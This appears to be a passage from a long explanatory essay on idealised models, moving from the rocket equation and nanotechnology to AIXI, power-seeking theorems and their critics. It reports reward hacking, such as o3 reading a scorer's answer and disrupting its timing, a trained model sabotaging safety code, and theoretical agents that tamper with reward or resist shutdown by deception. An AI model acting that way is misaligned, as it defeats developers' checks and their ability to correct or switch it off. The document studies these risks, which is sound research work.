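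This limit holds even if we know almost nothing about the rocket's design. The derivation uses conservation of momentum, which physicists have tested on many kinds of objects, and doesn't depend on the details of pumps, valves or alloys. The details it leaves out can only reduce the rocket's performance. For example, a leak or a badly shaped nozzle lowers the useful exhaust speed. Dropping empty tanks on the way up doesn't get round the limit, because a discarded tank gives less of a push than the same mass of exhaust.

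Tsiolkovsky could have set a limit without knowing how good engines would become. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of steam. If an engine turned all of that energy into motion, the exhaust would leave at √(2 × 13.4 million), or about 5,200 metres per second, and the mass ratio would still be about 6.

The equation doesn't show that anybody can build the rocket, which depends partly on whether metalworkers can make the tanks light enough. If tanks and engines make up a tenth of the mass of each stage, a single-stage rocket can carry a payload of 2 per cent of its launch mass into orbit, and a rocket with two stages that each provide half the change in velocity can carry about 7 per cent. If tanks and engines make up an eighth of the mass, the single-stage rocket cannot reach orbit even without a payload.

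A limit can also fail because somebody misdescribed the machine. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of nitroglycerine releases only about a tenth of the energy that a gram of anything needs to escape from the Earth. He concluded that nobody could shoot a rocket to the Moon. His figures were roughly right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket leaves nearly all of it behind, so the small part of the rocket that travels on can end up with far more energy per gram than the fuel contained.

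### Drexler's molecular machines

Drexler's own best-known proposal is much more controversial. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described machines the size of large molecules that would make products by holding reactive molecules in position, one reaction after another. He had to check, among many other things, that heat would not shake such a machine's arm off target. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about

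√(kT/stiffness) ≈ 0.02 nanometres

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. This is about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond, so an arm that stiff should hit the right atom nearly every time.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected in 2001 that a machine could not control a reaction just by hitting the right place, because the surrounding atoms also affect the reaction. He argued that the machine would need many tiny fingers, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes work without them. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and make the materials of living things, and he asked what would do the same job for the much wider range of products Drexler had in mind.

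The two men could disagree without questioning each other's arithmetic. The figure for the arm's vibration comes from physics as well tested as Tsiolkovsky's. Smalley doubted whether the chemistry would go as planned. Tsiolkovsky's limit follows from a single law, but no general law settles whether every reaction will work. Someone has to calculate or test each one, and a factory that depends on a hundred reactions fails if one essential reaction doesn't work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments. That seems right, given the evidence both men had offered. Enzymes show that some molecular machines are possible, but they are poor evidence for machines that build in diamond.

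### An ideal agent in one line

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced an ideal learning agent called AIXI. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and acts so as to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

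Time runs in cycles from 1 to m, the end of the agent's life. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ. The environment then returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- Each q is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and U is a computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program that gets any past observation wrong drops out.
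- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Because each program counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), every extra bit halves its weight, and simple environments count for most.
- The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end.
- The other sums average over everything the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action for a later cycle. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
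- "Arg max" picks the action to take now, which is the one with the highest total.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, and one is two bits longer than the other. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. Both programs give a reward of 1 for pressing a green button. For pressing a red button, the shorter program gives no reward and the longer one gives 4. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for green and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for red, so AIXI presses green.

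With two cycles left, AIXI presses red. Pressing green twice earns 2. Pressing red first reveals which program is right, so the agent earns 0 + 1 if it is the shorter one and 4 + 4 if it is the longer one, which averages 2.4. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, point out that AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to explore. It explores only when the information is likely to increase its total reward.

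### What the formula leaves out

Nobody could build this agent. If there are ten possible actions and ten possible results in each cycle, the next 20 cycles can go in 10⁴⁰ different ways, and AIXI considers all of them for every program that fits. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Hutter describes AIXI as only "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses at its next action that eventually settled on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* calls formal models of this kind "far from being a blueprint".

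Programmers have built rough approximations. One of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The formula also puts the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by the actions the agent sends out and the observations and rewards it receives. AIXI is not computable and considers only computable environments, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue defending AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, treats this as a more serious fault than the need for unlimited computing. A robot running a version of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. It could predict that its camera would break, but it would have no hypothesis in which its own thinking stops.

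An imaginary defender of AIXI suggests training the robot to be careful by lowering its reward whenever it lifts the anvil. The critic replies that the robot will notice people's hands moving towards a button just before each punishment. It may conclude that there would be no punishment without the hands, and that the anvil is harmless.

People use AIXI with both directions of fit, as a standard for programs to meet and as a prediction of what they will do. Hutter calls it a "gold standard" that practical programs should aim for, and a standard isn't wrong just because every existing program falls short of it. But someone who uses AIXI to predict what future machines will do is in the detective's position, and any mismatch is an error in the prediction.

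### Looking for hazards in advance

Muehlhauser and Hibbard use AIXI in this second way. They argue that engineers can test a system or prove things about its code only once it exists, whereas studying the mathematical structure of a broad class of agents can reveal dangers earlier. As a precedent, they cite Butler Lampson's work in computer security. In 1973 he used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking its user's data, and researchers then worked on it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that equations now let people define the behaviour of AI systems before anyone builds them.

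The main example is an agent that interferes with its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between changing the program that calculates the reward and feeding that program false information. An imaginary self-driving car, for instance, finds a fault in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without going anywhere.

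*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents modelled closely on AIXI, with two changes. Each agent can alter its own inputs through a "delusion box", and its code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out the argument as it applies to an agent that maximises reward. The reward lies between 0 and 1 in each cycle, and p is the agent's estimate of the probability that it has a working delusion box.

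If the agent uses the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box works, so this choice is worth at least p per cycle. If it doesn't use the box, it gets some average reward r, less than 1, in the case where the box exists, and at most 1 in the case where it doesn't. That choice is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore certainly use the box once

p > rp + (1 − p), which means p > 1/(2 − r)

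An agent that can get a reward of 0.9 per cycle honestly will use the box when it is more than 91 per cent sure that it has one. If it can get only 0.5, it needs to be more than 67 per cent sure. Since it can explore until it is nearly certain, it will end up deluding itself unless honest work gives the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a fixed goal and for one that tries to predict its observations. An agent that seeks knowledge behaved as intended, because it learns nothing from a box that shows it only what it chose to see. Their arguments are written formally, but Hibbard notes that they "are not complete proofs". Ring and Orseau also found that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximising agent acts exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Once it can give itself full reward, it can lose that reward only if something damages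 its code.

This second result depends on putting the agent's code into the environment. The original AIXI doesn't account for the possibility of being damaged, so it might smash its own hardware in pursuit of reward, while Ring and Orseau's version protects its hardware for the same purpose. Hutter considered whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, meaning hack its reward. He thought it probably wouldn't, because it would die and lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. According to a page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. They all started from much the same ideal agent, but their predictions depended on what they assumed about its body, which the formula doesn't mention.

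As a remedy, Hibbard proposes that an agent should first learn a model of the world and then value states of that model instead of its raw observations. He bases this on his concern for his dogs' happiness, which he judges from his beliefs about them even when they are out of sight. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him. He shows with two simple examples that such an agent does not use the delusion box. The designer still has to describe dogs, or whatever matters, before knowing how the agent will represent them, and Hibbard admits that the description may match nothing in the model.

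*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to people. An agent that has seized control of its reward will collect less reward if somebody switches it off, so its best policy includes preventing that, by deception if necessary. This follows from what it means to maximise reward over a long future. It applies to a real system only if training produces an agent that pursues reward in this way.

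### The case for ignoring computing limits

Yudkowsky defends work on agents like AIXI as unbounded analysis, which means asking how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. He argues that people who couldn't solve the problem even with that power are confused about what the problem is.

His example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on a chess-playing "automaton" that toured the United States, and correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside it. One of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, since in chess, unlike in arithmetic, no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to the end, label each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards to find the best move. Shannon estimated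 that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no computer could do this. But programmers now knew what to approximate, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The defence works well for some uses of AIXI. The delusion box, for example, refutes the general claim that an AI system will do what its designers meant as long as it is intelligent enough, since Ring and Orseau's agent has all the intelligence that the theory allows and still defeats the purpose of its reward. It doesn't matter here that nobody can build the agent, just as it didn't matter that no real city is like Schelling's board.

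### Why AIXI is not a rocket equation

Predicting what real machines will do is harder. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence and compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building a modern engine. The comparison is fair on that point, but thermodynamics also gives a limit on each engine's efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 40 per cent of the heat into work, whatever its design.

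AIXI's limit is on average performance, since no agent can earn a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. In one particular environment, a more specialised machine may do better, as Genewein and colleagues accept. An engineer planning a trading program cannot use AIXI to calculate the most money it could make, the way a rocket designer can calculate the largest possible payload. Nor could she infer from a limit on a machine's performance whether it will deceive its owners.

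The average also depends on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a permissible but badly chosen set of starting weights. An agent with these weights begins almost certain that it will get no further reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it sticks to the policy and never finds out that it was wrong. If the policy is to do nothing, the agent will do nothing, even though it satisfies the definition of perfect rationality. Tsiolkovsky's equation has no adjustable part that could change its result this much.

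Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that the original AIXI is uncomputable and so "not a subject of exploratory engineering". They rely instead on versions that a finite computer could run, and add that their results do not depend on infinite computation. This seems right for the delusion box, because the inequality needs an agent that estimates a probability and compares two expected rewards, and quite a small computer can do both.

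In other cases, removing the limits on computing also removes the cause of the behaviour. Early chess programs searched only a few moves ahead, so when one was about to lose its queen, it would sometimes give up one pawn and then another to push the loss beyond the last move it searched. This is called the horizon effect. Shannon's perfect player searches to the end of the game, so nobody could have discovered the fault by studying it. More computing power makes the effect rarer, but every program that people can actually run has to stop searching somewhere.

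Limits may also shape how a mind represents the world. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. He thinks this forces people to form rich inner models and broad abstractions, and that machines with faster connections may form different ones or none. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give large models some grasp of human abstractions, though they don't know whether it is enough. AIXI doesn't need abstractions, because it can consider every detail of every possible world. Its behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a system with limited memory will notice or overlook. Norton's ellipsoids are a similar case, since their surface-to-volume ratio doesn't approach that of the infinite cylinder, however long they become.

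Several researchers have tried to model the agent as part of its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a framework in which an agent can consider environments that contain agents like itself. This fixes AIXI's separation from its environment but leaves the question of computing limits largely unresolved.

### What trained systems have done

Apart from computing power, AIXI also differs from a trained AI system in how it uses reward. AIXI receives reward as an input and plans how to get more. Developers of a language model usually use reward only during training, to adjust the numbers inside the model, and the released model receives none. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that one should compare AIXI with a model's design and training procedure together, not with the finished model. They consider it an open question how far reinforcement learning leads models to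 plan as AIXI does.

By 2025 researchers had clear examples of trained systems that interfered with their own scores. In June of that year the research organisation METR described one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3 had been asked to write faster code. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer, and o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it. The code also disrupted the timing so that the scorer could not measure how long the work took. METR uses "reward hacking" for any exploitation of a loophole in scoring, but this case is close to the car that fakes its arrival.

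METR found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where it could read the whole scoring program, and in under 1 per cent on a larger set of other tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from the delusion-box argument, since a system that can see how its score is calculated has more chance to interfere. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. A likelier explanation than planning for reward is that o3's training had favoured whatever behaviour satisfied a scorer, and that o3 kept behaving this way even without a reward.

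Later in 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which such habits spread. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the tricks worked. One trick was to end the test program early with the signal for success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When working on the code of an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

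The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model cheated as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Ring and Orseau's argument gives no reason to expect this. Their agent maximises only reward, so telling it that cheating is acceptable might change its predictions but could not change its goal.

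## Theorems about power-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau's agent wants only reward, but a broader argument in AI safety covers agents with almost any goal. A robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, information and computing power are also useful for many goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described such "drives" in 2008. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as survival and resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is now called the instrumental convergence thesis.

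The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Critics reply that people who worry about this are picturing machines as human beings. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle part of the argument with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021).

### A robot in a corridor

The theorems are about Markov decision processes. Each consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy assigns an action to every state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more reward.

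Most such models discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the total reward could grow for ever, so Turner and colleagues compare the long-run average reward per step instead.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or go into a hall with doors to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and then stay for ever in whichever room it picks. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If later rewards aren't discounted, the time in the corridor and the hall doesn't matter, so the optimal policy leads to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, and three of them lie beyond the hall, so entering the hall is optimal with probability 3/4.

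The robot may enter the hall only because it wants to get to the kitchen, not because it likes the hall or staying on. With 20 rooms instead of three, the probability would be 20/21.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorem does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean a count of this kind. They start with any reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

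Their main theorem covers the case without discounting. Suppose swapping some labels turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, so that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. If the outcomes do not overlap, ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as ending up in the smaller. For the robot, the set of three rooms contains a copy of the set containing only the off state. Since programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid it.

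They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward under an optimal policy. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With our robot's rewards, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Entering the hall therefore counts as seeking power, even though the robot takes nothing from anybody by going into the kitchen.

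This definition of power doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the less powerful state is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from an international airport than from her local station, but she doesn't start most journeys by going to the airport.

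Turner and colleagues end the paper by conjecturing that agents who discount future rewards very little will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This conjecture goes well beyond the theorem. They say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, takes power away from others.

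### Changing one assumption at a time

The proof establishes only that the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. In Godfrey-Smith's three-step inference, one also has to show that real systems nearly satisfy those assumptions, and that systems which nearly satisfy them behave in nearly the same way as systems which satisfy them exactly. The robot's case is simple enough to check how much each assumption matters. The table gives the chance that entering the hall is optimal after a single change to the assumptions, with the rewards otherwise drawn as before.

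| Change | Chance that entering the hall is optimal |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The robot discounts, with γ = 0.9 | 72.5% |
| The robot discounts, with γ = 0.5 | 62.5% |
| The robot can't tell which door leads to which room | 50% |
| All three rooms always have the same reward | 50% |
| Disobeying an order to switch off costs half a point at every later step | 27% |
| Nine harmless resting states, which the robot can move between, replace the single off state | 25% |

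Discounting weakens the result only a little. The probability is 1/2 + γ/4, so it falls steadily as the robot discounts future rewards more heavily, but entering the hall is still more likely to be the better choice for any γ above zero.

Ignorance of the environment also has a gradual effect. If the robot reaches the room it wants with probability q and otherwise ends up in one of the three at random, the chance that the hall is optimal is 1/2 + q/4. A trained AI system doesn't know its whole environment, but it may know enough about the uses of money or computing time to keep much of the advantage. However, counting options that an agent can't find can be misleading. Turner and colleagues give the example of somebody buying a lottery ticket. She could choose the winning one, but it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win.

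The penalty for disobedience matters more. Half a point of reward is half the difference between the best and worst possible states, and a robot that permanently loses this much by disobeying usually does better to switch off. (A one-time penalty would make no difference, because it doesn't change an average over an endless future.) The theorem still holds for the penalised robot's reward function because it also counts every rearrangement of that function in which the penalty falls somewhere else, but the people in the building have to deal only with this robot.

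The last row shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Being off could be one state, or nine states that differ in the colour of a light. The modeller can't tell from the robot's surroundings which description to use. The result depends on which of these differences matter to the robot's goals.

### Agents that do not choose optimally

No trained system chooses optimally in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result holds without optimal choice if the decision-maker has a property called retargetability. Suppose that every setting of a decision-maker that leads to outcome set A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to outcome set B, and that no two original settings can be rearranged into the same new one. Then at least n times as many settings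 lead to B as to A.

In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can walk into a ghost and die, or go the other way and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and in four of them Pac-Man does best by surviving. A program that ignores the values and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two times in three. The tendency therefore doesn't require anything like a wish for power, but the program does have to choose between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Similarly, a robot that picks its direction in the corridor by tossing a coin, instead of picking a destination, enters the hall only half the time.

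The result can even reverse depending on what the reward functions assign value to. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a moment in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* when the player will die unless she climbs down a ladder. If reward functions assign value to outcomes, most of them favour climbing down. If they instead assign value to the five possible first moves, four-fifths of them favour one of the four moves that kill her.

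Some plausible decision-makers are not retargetable. Suppose our robot switches off when asked, unless the reward for being off is below some minimum. If three of the four rewards are above that minimum, the robot switches off in three-quarters of the arrangements, even though it could usually get a higher reward elsewhere. Engineers might well want a robot like this, and the theorem is no reason to think they can't build one.

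Turner and Tadepalli expect progress in AI to bring real systems closer to their model. DQN, an early game-playing program, was so bad at exploring that it never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later program, explores far better, and a programmer could probably send it to many places by changing the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. This reverses the usual order of de-idealisation, in which the model is changed to fit the system. Lima and Arun did the same when they removed the drag from their pendulum instead of adding it to the equation. But a developer who can direct a system to many tasks can also direct it to the ones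 she wants, so we cannot tell from retargetability alone where the system will end up.

### Spherical cows

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online exchange with Turner that thinking about optimal policies was a mistake from the start. He compared it to asking which arrangement of neurons would leave a human with the most descendants. Such a person would probably be born knowing a vast amount, so studying them wouldn't help predict what actual people do.

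Turner answered with the physicists' joke about the spherical cow. He argued that someone who works out how a spherical cow rolls downhill, and then asks which differences from real cows matter, is better off than someone who refuses to think about one at all. Ngo replied that Turner's cow was more like a sphere of infinite weight, which seems to roll downhill although the model actually predicts that it will swallow the hill. He made the same complaint about AIXI, which he regarded as brute-force search rather than intelligence, though the two look alike when computing power is unlimited.

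Turner had a good answer to part of this. He could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let himself be checkmated in two moves. If people can see that most goals go better when an agent stays switched on, a cleverer agent should see it too, even if it is far from optimal. The figures for discounting and for the robot's knowledge of the doors support this answer because they change smoothly.

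Ngo's other objection was that the goals a system learns may be nothing like a random selection of reward functions. Training might tend to produce agents that follow rules rather than agents that plan for outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important. Turner and Tadepalli also say in a footnote that training a network with a reward doesn't ensure that it ends up pursuing that reward. In a note he later added to the exchange, Turner accepted that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and called his own failure to listen a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using internally represented goals.

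Turner's later reading is considerably weaker than the original, on which anyone who knew the training reward could ask whether resisting shutdown was optimal for it. Now they first have to find out whether the trained system has goals of this kind, and what they are.

### From useful to pursued

Some philosophers accept the proofs but doubt that they support fears of catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

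Anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He raises five challenges to the use of power-seeking theorems in support of this claim:

- **Premise shifting.** The theorems establish something else, such as a tendency to keep options open.
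- **The wise fool.** The models treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity, yet describe its mind with simple tools from reinforcement learning.
- **Designer neutrality.** They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent, though those people will be trying to give it good goals.
- **Threat durability.** Engineers may be able to remove some of the modelled dangers easily.
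- **Amorality.** Many of the modelled agents have little moral understanding or motivation, and nobody has shown that real ones will be like that.

The charge of premise shifting seems clearly right. A robot that walks into a library keeps its options open without harming anyone, so the argument needs a further premise to connect keeping options open with taking power from people. The wise-fool objection is weaker, because a reward function can be as subtle as anyone likes and could give a low reward to every state in which people have lost control. The main problem is that the theorem counts such a function as only one of a great many possible arrangements of rewards. Thorstad's points about designers and morality amount to this objection.

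Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the strong claim by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If Turner and colleagues accept this, engineers have an easy remedy for power-seeking, which is to give agents a Dreamland. If they instead reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

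Thorstad also argues that rearranged reward functions have no influence on an agent's behaviour. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of wicked arrangements, but doesn't make him any more likely to have one.

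His evidence that AI systems would be similarly restrained is much weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do while carrying out a task. When METR asked o3 for faster code, for example, o3 took the answer from the scoring program instead.

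### Goals drawn at random

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* what we could predict about a very intelligent agent if its desires were random. Thorstad reports that Gallow found such an agent would tend towards only a few things: keeping its options open, keeping its present desires, and leaving less of the future to chance. *The Veto Variable* describes these tendencies as biases, not guarantees.

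The preference for certainty shows how small such a bias can be. Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen, go to the library, or take a faulty lift that is equally likely to stop at the cellar or the attic. With rewards drawn as before, the lift is the best choice 29 per cent of the time, while the kitchen and the library are each best 35 per cent of the time. The lift is best less often because its expected reward is the average of the rewards at its two destinations. Gallow also doubts that a preference for options would lead an agent to overpower humanity, because a world with fewer people to deal with might offer it fewer options.

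In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out a weakness in this kind of reasoning that affects arguments both for and against instrumental convergence. Developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all shape the goals of future systems, so instrumental convergence could hold for goals in general and still be irrelevant to the systems people actually build. Gallow's negative results may also fail to apply, because they assume that desires are a random sample. Bales and colleagues add that anyone with strong reasons to think future goals will be essentially arbitrary should state those reasons more clearly.

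In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. Instead of a Markov decision process, he considers any finite tree of choices and chance events, with an agent that maximises the expected value of the final outcome. He finds that power is useful for most goals in this setting, but that it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

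Another example with the robot shows how this can happen. The robot can go to either of two rooms that it is sure to reach, or try to reach any one of five others through a door that jams half the time and leaves it in the corridor. Suppose exactly one of these eight places, counting the corridor, contains something the robot wants. The unreliable door is then the better choice in six of the eight cases. Suppose instead that one of the eight places is dangerous and the rest are equally good. Choosing between the two certain rooms is then never worse, and it is better if the danger is in the corridor. Which option gives the robot more power therefore depends on whether its goals are more like finding something it wants or avoiding something dangerous.

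The difficulty disappears if one option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes, because no other option could serve any goal better. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This supports worries about superintelligence, but only for an agent that already has such a chance.

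*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence. This answers the complaint that nobody knows which distribution of goals to use. But the paper concedes that a direction without a size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, the robot with a penalty for disobedience also has an incentive to keep its options open, but it should usually still switch off.

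### How likely is it?

Defenders can reply that their argument doesn't assume that AI systems usually have random goals. Tarsney sets out their reasoning, though he is unsure how much weight it deserves. If pursuing power would serve most goals, and developers find it hard to be certain which goal they have instilled in a new system, they can't be extremely confident that it won't pursue power.

Some invented numbers show what this reply can and can't establish. Suppose that developers give a robot the goal they intended 95 per cent of the time, and that this goal leads it to switch off when asked. In the other 5 per cent of cases, its rewards are random, as in the corridor. The chance that it resists is then 5 per cent of 75 per cent, or a little under 4 per cent. If developers succeed only half the time, the chance is about 38 per cent. The theorem supplies the 75 per cent in both calculations,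 but optimists and pessimists disagree almost entirely about how often developers succeed. Even a chance of just under 4 per cent could be worrying, because among 100 such robots with independent faults, the chance that at least one resists is about 98 per cent.

The assumption that failed goals are random is also doubtful. A developer who misses the intended goal will often come close, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Other failures may be much worse than a randomly chosen goal, for instance if training rewards a system for finishing its task and never for stopping. Counting arrangements does not account for either possibility.

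The theorems support the claim that seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, can be optimal for a great many goals. They refute the argument that a machine without a survival instinct could have no reason to resist being switched off, just as Schelling's coin model refutes the idea that only extreme preferences can produce extreme segregation. They do not show that power-seeking is likely in the systems people will build. That could still be true, but showing it would require evidence about what training does to a system's goals, how much power would help achieve those goals, and what the system would give up to gain power.

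## Laboratory stand-ins for future AI systems

The theorems about power-seeking do not establish how training affects a system's goals. Researchers can study this in existing AI systems, and some deliberately produce in them the behaviour they fear in future ones. In 2023 a group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed doing this as a research programme in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The group was most worried about systems that deceive the people training them, and said there was almost no strong empirical evidence about such systems.

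One of its suggested experiments involves a person who scores a language model's answers, prefers short ones and doesn't know Spanish. The researchers give the model this information and train it to please that person. Then they ask it to translate a text into Spanish and see whether it gives a short but incorrect translation.

If researchers push a model hard towards some behaviour, they can show only that the behaviour is possible. If the behaviour appears in a realistic setting despite developers' efforts to avoid it, that is evidence about how likely it is. Most experiments fall between these extremes, and the group hoped to use the amount of unrealistic steering needed to produce a failure as a measure of how far away that failure was.

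One reader commented that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" reveal little about what a model would do without it. Another replied that the amount of training needed to make a model adopt a policy measures how strongly the model is disposed against it. The reply seems right for comparing two policies or two models, but a forecast would also require knowing how strongly future training will push models towards the policy.

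### Mice, flies and squid

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the laboratory mouse, that researchers study partly to learn about other species. *Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020) distinguishes an organism's representational target, the phenomenon it is used to study, from its representational scope, the range of species the results are supposed to cover. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, which studied heredity in fruit flies in the early twentieth century, claimed a very wide scope, applying its findings to moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants.

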